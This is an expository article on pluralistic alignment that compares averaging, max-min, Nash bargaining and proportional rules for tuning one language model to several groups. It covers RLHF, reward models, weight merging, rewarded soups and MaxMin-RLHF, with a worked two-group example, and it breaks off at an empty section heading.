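# Averaging, max-min and bargaining rules for aligning one model to several groups

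## Several groups, one model: the choice of a rule

Developers tune large language models on human judgements of their answers. The people judging often disagree, sometimes along group lines. One group may want blunt answers to a contested question while another wants cautious ones. A developer who releases one model for everybody, rather than a separate model for each group, needs a rule for turning these conflicting wishes into a single way of answering. Research on this problem is called pluralistic alignment, and it takes its candidate rules from welfare economics, voting theory and bargaining theory. The main candidates are maximising the groups' average satisfaction, helping the worst-served group first, picking the outcome of an idealised bargain, and guaranteeing each group a share in proportion to its size.

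A popular shortcut is to tune one model per group and then average the models' parameters. The merged model will still serve some groups better than others, so whoever sets the proportions of the average also decides how well it serves each group, even though the step looks technical and doesn't require anyone to state a rule.

### From judgements to a policy

The standard way to tune a model on people's judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version in which people picked the best of four answers to a prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used RLHF to tune OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise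 comparisons.

The comparisons train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a number. Training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that *a* is chosen about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the recorded choices as closely as possible. Since the formula uses only gaps, a reward model has no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the example answers written by the contractors scored 0 on average. The choice of zero is harmless with one reward model but less so with several, as shown below.

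The language model itself is, for this purpose, a policy: a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Tuning raises the probability of high-scoring answers, but a reward model is only an estimate, and a policy that chases its scores without limit ends up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, the model as it stood before preference tuning. The charge is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution lies from another. With π for the policy, π₀ for the reference model and β for the strength of the penalty, tuning maximises

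expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

and the best possible policy has a simple form: π(answer) is proportional to π₀(answer) × e^(reward/β). (Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, derive the same form but use β for the inverse quantity, so their large β is a weak penalty.)

Suppose three answers *a*, *b* and *c* score 1, 0 and 0.7, and the reference model gives them equal probability. With β = 0.5, the best policy chooses *a* 59% of the time, *c* 33% and *b* 8%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, it chooses *a* 95% of the time and *c* nearly all the rest, even though *a* scores only 0.3 more than *c*.

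All of this treats disagreement among annotators as noise in one person's judgments. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so two trained people would choose differently in more than a quarter of comparisons. They acknowledged that the result reflects a specific group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers. When such a split reflects real differences in what people want, fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons already combines their preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that, given full knowledge of how the population splits on every pair and a reward model that can give any answer any score, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score. This is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Developers who pool comparisons are therefore using a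 voting rule from the eighteenth century, mostly without having chosen it.

Pooling can also hide an answer acceptable to both sides. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which half the population values three answers at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Every answer then wins half of its contests, so the pooled reward model gives all three the same score, and an arbitrary tie-break may leave half the population with an answer it values at 0. Zhong and colleagues propose keeping a group label on every comparison, learning a separate reward for each group, and only then applying an openly chosen rule. Halpern and colleagues report that the missing information can also come from collecting two comparisons per person instead of one, which under mild conditions is enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one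 split between strong opposing tastes.

### Merging the groups' models

With a reward model for each group, a developer can tune a model for each group, and the question becomes how to get back to one. Weight merging does it by arithmetic on the parameters, the billions of numbers that define a network. (The "weights" in the name are these parameters and have nothing to do with the weight that a rule gives to a group.) For two models with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the simplest merge is

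θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

where λ is the merge coefficient. At λ = 1 the merge returns the first model and at λ = 0 the second. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports such a series for the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 families, running from the pre-trained model at one end to the instruction-tuned model at the other, mostly along a curved path instead of a straight line. Making the intermediate models took no further training and no graphics processors. That cheapness is much of merging's appeal, also in rewarded soups, the method at the centre of the case for averaging.

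The weighted average above can also be written in terms of task vectors. A task vector is a tuned model's parameters minus those of the shared starting model, τ = θ₁ − θ₀. Adding λ times one group's task vector and 1 − λ times the other's to θ₀ gives exactly the same average. But the coefficients on task vectors need not sum to 1, so a developer can also amplify both groups' changes or subtract one of them.

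Averaging two independently trained networks usually does not produce a working network. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that the order of the hidden units in a layer is arbitrary, so the average blends units with unrelated functions. Models tuned from the same starting point keep their units lined up, and they tend to lie in one region of parameter space where the training loss stays low along the straight line between them. If the loss is smooth and both models are near a minimum, the extra loss at the halfway point is at most a constant times the squared distance between them. Merging works well for nearby models and badly for models that tuning has pulled in opposing directions, though Song and Zheng call a full theory of which abilities survive elusive.

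The merged network works, but this does not make λ a group's weight in any rule. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) compares merged models with models trained directly for a target balance between reward and harmlessness. Merging had the smallest average gap of any method across the two scores combined, but at a target weight of 0.9 on reward, the merged models fell well short of the directly trained one. The paper calls merging an interpolation heuristic. That seems right, though the evidence comes from a single training run and concerns two objectives rather than two groups of people.

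### The rules

Group utility is how well a model's answers satisfy one group, and in practice the estimate comes from a reward model trained on that group's judgements. A policy that randomises gives each group its expected utility: an answer worth 1 to a group, given half the time, contributes ½. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, write the general problem as maximising W(π) = F(U₁(π), …, Uₙ(π)), where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of n groups under policy π. The rule is the function F, and Cai and colleagues note that the behaviour of methods of this kind depends strongly on it. With w₁ to wₙ for the groups' weights, which sum to 1:

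- The averaging rule (economists call it utilitarian) maximises w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ.
- The max-min rule (egalitarian) maximises the smallest of U₁, …, Uₙ.
- The Nash bargaining rule maximises the product of (U₁ − d₁)^w₁ to (Uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ, where dᵢ is group i's fallback utility, meaning what it gets if the groups reach no agreement. With equal weights the choice is the same as under the plain product of gains.
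- A proportional share is a guarantee instead of a maximum. In its simplest form, a group that makes up a fraction α of the population gets at least α times the utility that its own best policy would give it, if utilities start at 0. A random-dictator lottery, which serves each group's own model with probability equal to the group's population share, meets it directly.

With fallbacks of 0 and equal weights, averaging, Nash and max-min are the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum of the groups' utilities, and *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists them in that form. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats all three as cases of the power mean, which raises each utility to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. At p = 1 this is averaging. As p falls towards 0 it becomes the Nash rule, and as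 p goes to minus infinity only the worst-off group counts. Halpern and colleagues illustrate the difference between averaging and Nash with two answers. One gives everybody a utility of 2, and the other gives half the people 3 and the rest 1. Both average 2, but Nash favours the first answer because 2 × 2 is greater than 3 × 1.

Bargaining theory offers other rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) discusses the others alongside the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

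Switching F is easy in code, but the effect on real outputs can be hard to see. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) reports an experiment in which a reward model predicted each participant's score for candidate statements, and one parameter switched the selection rule between mean, product and minimum. When people judged the selected statements, the utilitarian choice (the mean) scored higher on the egalitarian measure, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Noise is a plausible explanation, because a minimum depends on a single predicted score, whereas errors in a mean partly cancel.

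### Two groups and three answers

The following example uses numbers invented for this reference. Its utilities are exact, so only the rule and the weights can change the result.

Group A is 80% of people and group B is 20%. A prompt has three possible answers, whose values to A and B are (1, 0) for answer a, (0, 1) for answer b and (0.7, 0.4) for the compromise c. The model may randomise among them, both groups' fallbacks are 0, and there is no KL penalty.

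A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives one group more without giving another group less. A coin toss between a and b yields (0.50, 0.50) and fails the test, because answering c five times in six and b one time in six yields (0.58, 0.50), which is better for A and no worse for B. The same goes for any policy that puts some probability on a and some on b. Only two kinds of policy survive:

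- mixing a and c, with probability t on c, which yields (1 − 0.3t, 0.4t);
- mixing c and b, with probability s on b, which yields (0.7 − 0.7s, 0.4 + 0.6s).

Under averaging with population weights, answer a scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, answer c scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, and answer b scores 0.20. A mixture of answers can't score higher than the best answer in it, so the best policy always answers a, and group B gets nothing.

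With equal weights the plain sums are 1 for a, 1 for b and 1.1 for c. The best policy always answers c.

The Nash rule with population weights maximises A's utility to the power 0.8 times B's utility to the power 0.2. Along the mixtures of a and c, the logarithm of this product is 0.8 ln(1 − 0.3t) + 0.2 ln(0.4t). The slope is zero where 0.24/(1 − 0.3t) = 0.2/t, which gives t = 2/3 and the point (0.80, 0.27). Moving past c towards b lowers the product.

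When the two groups have equal weight, the Nash product rises from a to c and a little beyond. Beyond c, it equals 0.7(1 − s)(0.4 + 0.6s), which is largest at s = 1/6. This maximum is at the point (0.58, 0.50), where the product is 0.292, compared with 0.280 at c.

Under max-min, group B is still worse off at c, so the policy must shift some weight s from c to b until both groups get the same. Setting 0.7 − 0.7s = 0.4 + 0.6s gives s = 3/13, and each group gets about 0.54. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule selects the same point here because each group's best possible gain is 1.

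| Rule | Weights (A, B) | Policy | A's utility | B's utility | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 80, 20 | always a | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Nash | 80, 20 | a 33%, c 67% | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| Averaging | 50, 50 | always c | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Nash | 50, 50 | c 83%, b 17% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Max-min | none | c 77%, b 23% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

All five policies are Pareto-optimal, and each step down the table makes group A worse off and group B better off. Pareto-optimality therefore rules out the coin toss but gives no reason to choose one of the five over another. An engineer who reports that a merged model is "on the Pareto front" has not yet said how it trades one group's interests against the other's. The last column does not settle the choice either. It favours the top row because it shows the population-weighted average, which is what the top row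 maximises. A column for the worst-off group would favour the bottom row for the same reason.

The comparison also assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both groups. Suppose group B's reward model had a scale twice as wide, so that b scored 2 and c scored 0.8 for B. Equal-weight averaging would then switch from c to b, and group A's utility would drop from 0.70 to 0. The max-min policy would also shift, in A's favour. The Nash policy would not change, because doubling B's utilities doubles every product. This matters in practice because, under Bradley–Terry, a wide gap between scores means that annotators chose consistently. In a plain sum of raw scores, a group whose members agree with one another can therefore outweigh a group that cares just as much but judges less uniformly.

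### Weights are a separate decision

The table shows averaging and Nash with both equal and population weights, and the weights affect the result at least as much as the rule does. Switching from equal to population weights takes group B from 0.40 to 0 under averaging and from 0.50 to 0.27 under Nash. Keeping equal weights and switching from averaging to Nash moves B by only 0.10. Averaging also changes its choice abruptly as the weights shift. It picks a when A's weight is above 4/7 (about 57%), c in the narrow band between 6/13 (about 46%) and 4/7, and b below 6/13.

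None of the rules supplies the weights. Zhong and colleagues take the groups and their weights as given, which is reasonable for a theory of aggregation, but a developer still has to choose them. Weighting groups by population is appealing if each person should count once. Giving each group equal weight protects minorities, but the result depends on how the groups are defined. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under equal weighting, splitting one perspective into two can increase its influence even though nobody has changed their mind.

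In the example, if group A is split into two halves with identical tastes and each of the three groups gets a third of the weight, A's members hold two thirds between them. That is above the 57% threshold, so averaging switches from c to a, and group B falls from 0.40 to 0. Under the Nash rule, the same split moves the result from (0.58, 0.50) to (0.70, 0.40). The max-min result stays the same, because a second copy of A cannot change which group is worst off. Max-min has no weights to dispute, but people can still dispute which groups to include, because any included group, however small, may determine the outcome.

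## The case for averaging

In the worked example, averaging with population weights gave group B nothing, so the rule needs a good argument. There is one, and its premises don't involve sums or averages.

### Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s many economists had stopped treating social welfare as a sum of measurable utilities. They left the form of the welfare function (the F of the previous section) to each person's value judgements. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem that narrows this choice a great deal. It has three premises:

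- Each individual ranks lotteries over outcomes as expected-utility theory requires, so that a lottery is worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.
- Society, or an impartial observer ranking on its behalf, does the same.
- A Pareto condition holds. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society, and if one lottery is better for somebody and worse for nobody, society ranks it higher.

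It follows that social utility is an affine function of the individual utilities, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, as Mongin (1994) states the result in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*.

The theorem suits language models, because a policy already is a lottery over answers. Take the two groups of the example as the individuals. Every policy yields a pair of expected utilities (U_A, U_B). By the Pareto condition, two policies with the same pair have the same social value, so social value W depends only on the pair. Now mix two policies half and half. Each group's utility for the mixture lies halfway between its utilities for the two policies, and by the second premise W lies halfway too. Other proportions work the same way. A function that behaves like this under every mixture is a flat plane over the (U_A, U_B) diagram, and the formula for a plane is

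W = w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B + constant

The Pareto condition makes both weights positive, since W has to rise when one group gains and the other loses nothing.

The case for averaging rests mostly on independence, a condition of expected-utility theory. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states that if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better. Likewise, if two prospects are equally good, they remain so after the mixing. Max-min violates this condition. It scores answer a at 0, because B gets nothing, and answer b at 0, because A gets nothing. Under independence, a coin toss between them should also score 0, but max-min scores it at 0.5. The equal-weight Nash product also violates independence, since it scores each answer at 0 and the toss at 0.25.

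Somebody who finds the toss fairer than always answering a can reasonably reject the second premise. But breaking independence can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a second prompt, just as common as the first, mirrors it, with three answers worth (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.7). Equal-weight averaging picks the compromise on both prompts, and each group gets (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 on average. Max-min applied to each prompt separately gives each group 0.538, and the equal-weight Nash rule gives each 0.542. A developer can fix this by applying max-min or Nash to the groups' totals over all prompts, but must then know in advance which prompts will come in and how often. Averaging leads to the same policy whether it is applied to each prompt or to the totals.

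The theorem does not determine the weights, or when one unit of utility for A equals one unit for B. These are the same problem, because utilities of this kind have no natural unit. Doubling all of B's utilities while halving B's weight leaves every social ranking unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

Scholars also dispute whether the theorem supports utilitarianism at all. Mongin notes that the economist Amartya Sen and others objected to using it that way, and Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, describe its premises, including the Pareto principle, as ethically loaded. One difficulty is that the utility numbers represent how a person ranks gambles, and treating them as amounts of well-being requires a further argument. Reward model scores come from how consistently annotators choose one answer over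 another, which is neither an attitude to gambles nor an amount of well-being. Citing Harsanyi is therefore not enough to justify adding up reward scores. A developer would also have to show that those scores are the quantities whose weighted sum the theorem supports.

### Rewarded soups

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), which brought weight merging into preference tuning, also targets a weighted sum of rewards. The paper starts from the approach of training a separate model for each trade-off between preferences. With two rewards R₁ and R₂, a developer trains each model on (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂ for a different weight μ. Small changes in μ can change the result a lot, so covering the range of possible preferences takes many training runs.

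Rewarded soups needs one fine-tuning run per reward, each starting from the same pre-trained model. The developer then merges the tuned models using various values of λ and keeps the merged model that scores best on the user's own reward over some validation prompts. Choosing λ requires no further training, only generating and scoring some answers.

A short lemma links merging to averaging. If the merged models, taken over all values of λ, cover the whole Pareto front, then some λ gives the best model for any user whose satisfaction is a weighted sum of the rewards, because that user has a best point on the front. Rame and colleagues also found in image captioning, with two word-overlap scores as rewards, that setting λ to the user's own weight came close to the best choice. They concede that weighted sums cannot express every kind of preference. They treat the assumption about the front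 as a working hypothesis and support it with experiments and a proof for a simplified case. It depends on the tuned models staying close enough to each other for merging to work.

For text, Rame and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, to summarise. One reward model scored summaries for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. They compared the curve of merged models with the curve from direct training on weighted rewards, using hypervolume, here the area between a curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Merging did well for a method that used only two training runs. On Reuters news it scored 0.367 against 0.340 for direct training, about 8% worse, and on Reddit posts it scored 1.176 against 1.186, about 1% better.

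The evidence is weaker for groups with opposed values. Completeness and factuality can conflict in a summary, but everyone wants both. In the other text tasks, such as answering technical questions and acting as an assistant, the reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed in their architecture and training. In the image-generation experiment, the rewards overlapped enough that mixing a little of the model tuned on one aesthetic score into the model tuned on another improved both scores. This cannot happen when each side's gain is the other's loss.

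The results were different on a task where the goals conflicted. Rame and colleagues trained a vision model to draw boxes around objects described in text, and tuning it for small objects made it worse on large ones. Changing λ shifted performance between the two, but an even average of the specialised models performed only about as well as the model had before this tuning. Training directly on the combined reward did no better. Merging seems to have found the little compromise that was possible.

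Who chooses λ also matters. In rewarded soups, the user whose reward the model will serve chooses it, and Rame and colleagues consider this more transparent and fairer than having engineers fix the trade-off before training. Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied the same idea to individual users, merging models tuned for different preferences to match what each user asks for. This part of the case for merging no longer applies when a developer ships one merged model to several groups, because the groups don't choose λ themselves.

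### Whether preference training maximises the average

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons, which already combines their preferences in a particular way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes training losses as implicit aggregation rules. The pooled loss ranks answers by Borda score, which counts wins, and the answer with the most wins may not have the highest average utility. Developers who want to maximize average utility therefore can't rely on pooling alone.

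Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far apart the two can be. They assume that each person's utilities range from 0 to 1 and that people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the utility gap multiplied by a number γ that is the same for everybody. (They call it β, but that letter already denotes the KL penalty.) A higher γ means people choose their preferred answer more reliably. At γ = 4.6, a person picks an answer worth 0 over an answer worth 1 in 1% of comparisons.

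If people never made mistakes, their choices would show which answer they prefer but not how strongly. Mistakes carry some information about strength, because someone who barely prefers one answer will pick the other nearly half the time. If one person judged the same pair many times, with independent mistakes, the frequencies would show the size of the utility gap between the answers. But annotators judge few pairs, and anonymous pooled data show only how often each answer won overall. An answer's win rate would still measure the average gap if the chance of choosing it rose in proportion to the gap. In the Bradley–Terry model, however, that chance levels off as the gap grows, so a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one.

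Suppose the 80% in group A value answer x at 0.15 and y at 0, while the 20% in group B value x at 0 and y at 1. The average utility is 0.12 for x and 0.20 for y. With γ = 4.6, A's members pick x about two thirds of the time and B's members pick it 1% of the time, so x wins just over 53% of all comparisons. The pooled reward model therefore scores x higher, and a policy that maximises this reward chooses x, even though y has about 1.7 times the average utility.

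Distortion is the worst such ratio over all possible populations, assuming an unlimited supply of comparisons. No method can avoid it entirely. Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority values one answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the majority has a faint preference for all the other answers. They balance the group sizes so that every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. The minority's answer has the highest average utility by far, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest. With many possible answers, the guaranteed loss approaches the factor

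D = (γ/2) × (1 + e^(−γ)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

which is about 2.34 at γ = 4.6. This limit applies to every method when each person supplies one comparison. With two or more comparisons per person, a cleverer method might use the pattern within one person's choices to get below D, but Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF can't.

They give bounds for three methods. DPO (direct preference optimisation) tunes the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and in their setting it produces the same policy as RLHF. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every other permitted policy. Like the Nash bargaining rule, it is named after the mathematician John Nash, but it involves no bargaining or fallback utilities.

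| Method | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | more than D, at most D² | can grow exponentially with γ; no bound at all for some ways of pairing answers |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least D | at least D |

At γ = 4.6, D² is about 5.5. The right-hand column matters more because developers almost always hold the policy near the reference model, and RLHF does much worse there. The proof uses three answers, p, q and r. The majority values r at 1, p at 1/γ and q at 0. A small minority values q at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve r, but the reference model almost never produces r, so under the KL limit tuning can only shift probability between p and q. With γ = 4.6, a minority of 5%, and r a hundred times as common in the comparison data as p or q, q beats r in 5.9% of their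 comparisons and p beats r in 5.0%. RLHF therefore scores q above p and moves the policy towards q, even though q's average utility is 0.05 and p's is 0.21. The majority is worse off in this example, so distortion is not a measure of harm to minorities.

Nash learning avoids this problem because its policy must be preferred at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. All of these results are worst cases, though. The exponential bound requires comparison data very different from the reference model's output, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF does when the two match.

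The results count against pooled RLHF as a way of averaging more than against averaging itself. If a group's members want much the same things, the separate reward models that Zhong and colleagues propose can recover its utility gaps, and a developer can then average those. Rewarded soups also starts from separate rewards. But separate reward models can't supply the common scale, which Gölz and colleagues assume when they give everyone the same γ and the same range from 0 to 1.

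Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, trace the loss to individual annotators. They assume that each annotator's utility is a linear function of fixed features of the answers. For each training source (one annotator judging one query), they calculate how total welfare would change if that source counted slightly more. This effect is the product of how far the annotator's choice probability departs from the trained model's and how much a shift in that direction affects welfare once the model is in use.

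If the training data weighted the sources optimally for average utility, this effect would be zero for every source. Otherwise the developer could raise welfare by giving more weight to the sources with positive effects. RLHF training settles at a stationary point, where its prediction errors cancel over the whole dataset. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the welfare effects there are zero only on average across the sources. The effects must average out to zero whether the weighting is good or bad, because raising every source's weight in proportion leaves the dataset unchanged.

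According to the same paper, if training and use involve the same mix of queries, pooled RLHF has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as drawing a random annotator for each query and following that person's choice. With only answers a and b available and annotators who never make mistakes, the model would answer a 80% of the time and b 20%. The groups would get 0.80 and 0.20, for an average of 0.68 per person, compared with 0.80 under averaging. This holds for a model that answers with the reward model's own choice probabilities, as a KL-penalised policy does at β = 1 when its reference model gives both answers equal probability. With a weaker penalty, the same rewards push the model towards always answering a. In both cases the outcome depends on how many people prefer each answer, not on how much they have at stake.

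When annotators make mistakes, their choices partly reveal how strong their preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that any annotator then gains by choosing as if their preferences were stronger than they are.

### Who bears the loss

A developer who overcomes these problems and maximises the true average still faces the standard objection that a sum ignores who bears the loss. In the worked example, moving from the compromise c to answer a gives each member of A another 0.3 and takes 0.4 from each member of B, which is all they had. Weighted by population, the gain is 0.24 and the loss is 0.08, so averaging selects a.

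Utilitarians often reply that diminishing returns protect the worst-off. If the first bit of good service matters more to people than the last bit, taking service from those who have least lowers the sum most, so maximising the sum favours a more equal outcome. Suppose the example's numbers measure quality of service, and well-being is the cube root of quality. Then c scores 0.86 and a scores 0.80, so averaging picks c. With a square root, c scores 0.796 and averaging still picks a. The protection depends on how steeply returns diminish, and a large enough gain to the majority will still override it. The reply fails if the numbers are already utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, because they then already include any diminishing returns, and the developer can't count those twice. Nor is there any guarantee that reward-model scores have the right curvature.

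Another reply is that a model answers a huge number of prompts, so a group that loses on one will win on another. Under population weights, B gets its way whenever its members have more than four times as much at stake as A's. B may therefore do well overall if the groups care about different things, but a large number of prompts doesn't guarantee this. In the mirrored pair of prompts above, population-weighted averaging picks A's favourite answer both times, and B gets nothing. The reply also depends on training data that record how much each group has at stake. In the example with x and y, B's members had almost seven times as much at stake as A's, and pooled RLHF still chose the answer they liked less.

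Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements on language-model answers, using fifteen features to describe each answer. Under both pooled RLHF and the policy that maximises average utility, some annotators were worse off, even averaged over all the queries, than if the model had picked between answers at random. Two of their other datasets, on kidney allocation and food donations, look more favourable to the reply, since people there mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences and differed in how strongly they held them.

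## The case for the worst-off group

Averaging allows any loss to a small group if enough other people gain. Egalitarians reject this because the group that loses receives none of the majority's gain. The max-min rule avoids this trade-off by ranking policies only by the utility of the worst-served group.

### The egalitarian argument

Economists often call max-min Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, although his own principle concerns primary goods, such as income and opportunities, rather than preference satisfaction. Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* analyses the version that compares utilities. His best-known example concerns a disabled person who gets half as much utility as somebody else from any given income. Maximising total utility gives the disabled person less money, because the other person gets more utility from the same amount. Sen thought this was backwards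 and proposed that whoever is worse off at every level of income should receive more, an equity condition that max-min satisfies.

Sen himself did not endorse max-min, objecting that it ignores how much everyone else loses and how many of them there are. In the worked example, when the compromise c is replaced by the max-min policy, each member of A loses 0.16 and each member of B gains 0.14. Since A is four times as large as B, the total loss is nearly five times the total gain.

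Max-min can also be wasteful. Suppose that on some prompt B gets 0.3 from every answer, while A gets 1 from one answer and 0.3 from another. The minimum is 0.3 either way, so max-min ranks the two answers equally. Leximin, a refinement that Sen also discussed, breaks such ties by comparing the second worst-off groups, then the third if those are also tied, and so on. Here it picks the answer that gives A 1. A leximin choice is always Pareto-optimal, but a max-min choice may not be. Exact ties hardly ever occur with estimated utilities, so a developer would have to decide how close counts as a tie.

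Max-min needs no population weights, but it requires comparing the groups' utility levels to find which is worse off. Bradley–Terry reward models don't provide that comparison because their scores have no natural zero. If a developer adds 0.3 to all of B's scores, the reward model predicts B's choices exactly as well as before, and averaging still picks the same policy. Under max-min, however, the model now always answers c, where A has 0.7 and B appears to have the same. B's real utility drops from 0.54 to 0.40.

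### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the rule into preference tuning. They start with a theorem about training on pooled comparisons. A group's alignment gap is how much better it would do, by its own reward and after the KL penalty, with a model tuned for it alone than with the pooled model. For a group that makes up a fraction η of the annotators, they give the bound

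gap ≥ C × ε × (1 − η) / β²

β is the strength of the KL penalty, and C combines constants that depend on the reward model's features and the smoothness of the training problem. ε measures how unusual the group's preferences are. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preference distributions, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to at most 1. With more groups, ε is this group's distance from some other group minus the largest distance of any third group from that same group. The theorem covers only groups with a positive ε.

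The bound grows as a group gets smaller because the pooled reward model fits a mixture in which each group counts by its share. A weaker KL penalty makes things worse, since the policy then follows the ill-fitting reward further. In the worked example, 1 − η is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so the bound is four times as high for B. (The proof sketch goes through a squared distance, which would give the square of ε(1 − η), so I would trust the bound's direction more than its exact size.)

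Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but when groups want different answers, any single model falls short of the best outcome for at least one of them. The max-min policy in the example leaves both groups 0.46 short of their own best. The theorem is therefore an argument for learning a separate reward for each group, and a developer who does that can still average the rewards. The egalitarian rule is a further premise, which they take from Sen. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) similarly places the harm to minorities in the reward-learning step, before anyone tunes a policy.

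Training a separate reward model for each group requires knowing who belongs to which group. Where labels are missing, MaxMin-RLHF finds the groups by expectation-maximisation. The developer picks the number of groups and starts with one rough reward model for each. Each round assigns every annotator to the reward model that makes that person's choices most probable, then retrains each model on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it. The rounds repeat until the assignments settle.

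At each step of policy training, the algorithm estimates every group's utility under the current policy, finds the group with the lowest, and updates the policy to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty. When another group has the lowest utility, the updates switch to that group.

This loop amounts to averaging with weights that keep changing. A weighted average of the groups' utilities is lowest when all the weight is on the worst-served group, so maximising the minimum is the same as maximising an average against an opponent who chooses the weights. In the example, the opponent's best choice is 6/13 for A and 7/13 for B. At those weights, answers b and c tie at 0.54 and a scores 0.46, and the max-min policy is the mixture of b and c that serves both groups equally. With small steps and no KL penalty, the loop would spend about 6 updates in 13 on A, whatever A's share of the population.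 (The same search can run over merge coefficients instead of training steps.)

### Early results with simulated annotators

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and the other 20% preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced short, positive ones. The two preferences are easy to reconcile, since a short review can be positive.

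For the larger experiments, Chakraborty and colleagues tuned Tulu2-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, and used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with different preferences. They first trained reward models on pooled data from two groups, mixed in different ratios. With equal numbers, the reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. At ten to one, its accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing. Most of the minority's drop in accuracy had already occurred at two to one, where the figure was 48.8%.

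They then compared the tuned models with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives win rates in per cent for the two groups in each of three simulated populations.

| Population | Max-min | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| P2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

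The minority does 10 to 15 points better under max-min than under pooled training with a ten-to-one split. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so no single difference is strong evidence, though all three favor max-min. The max-min models also seem to have been trained with evenly split annotators. If so, the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison, and the second group's advantage there is 8, 2 and 3 points. The experiment also wouldn't show whether the clustering step can find a minority a tenth of the majority's size.

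Max-min training did not make the other group worse off here. That suggests the benefit came from having two reward models, because a rule that only shifted service from one group to the other would have left one of them worse off. Averaging the same two reward models would have tested this, but all the baselines use a single pooled reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says methods like this make the aggregation rule more explicit, but adds that some of the links to social choice are not yet settled practice.

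### One group that is hard to please

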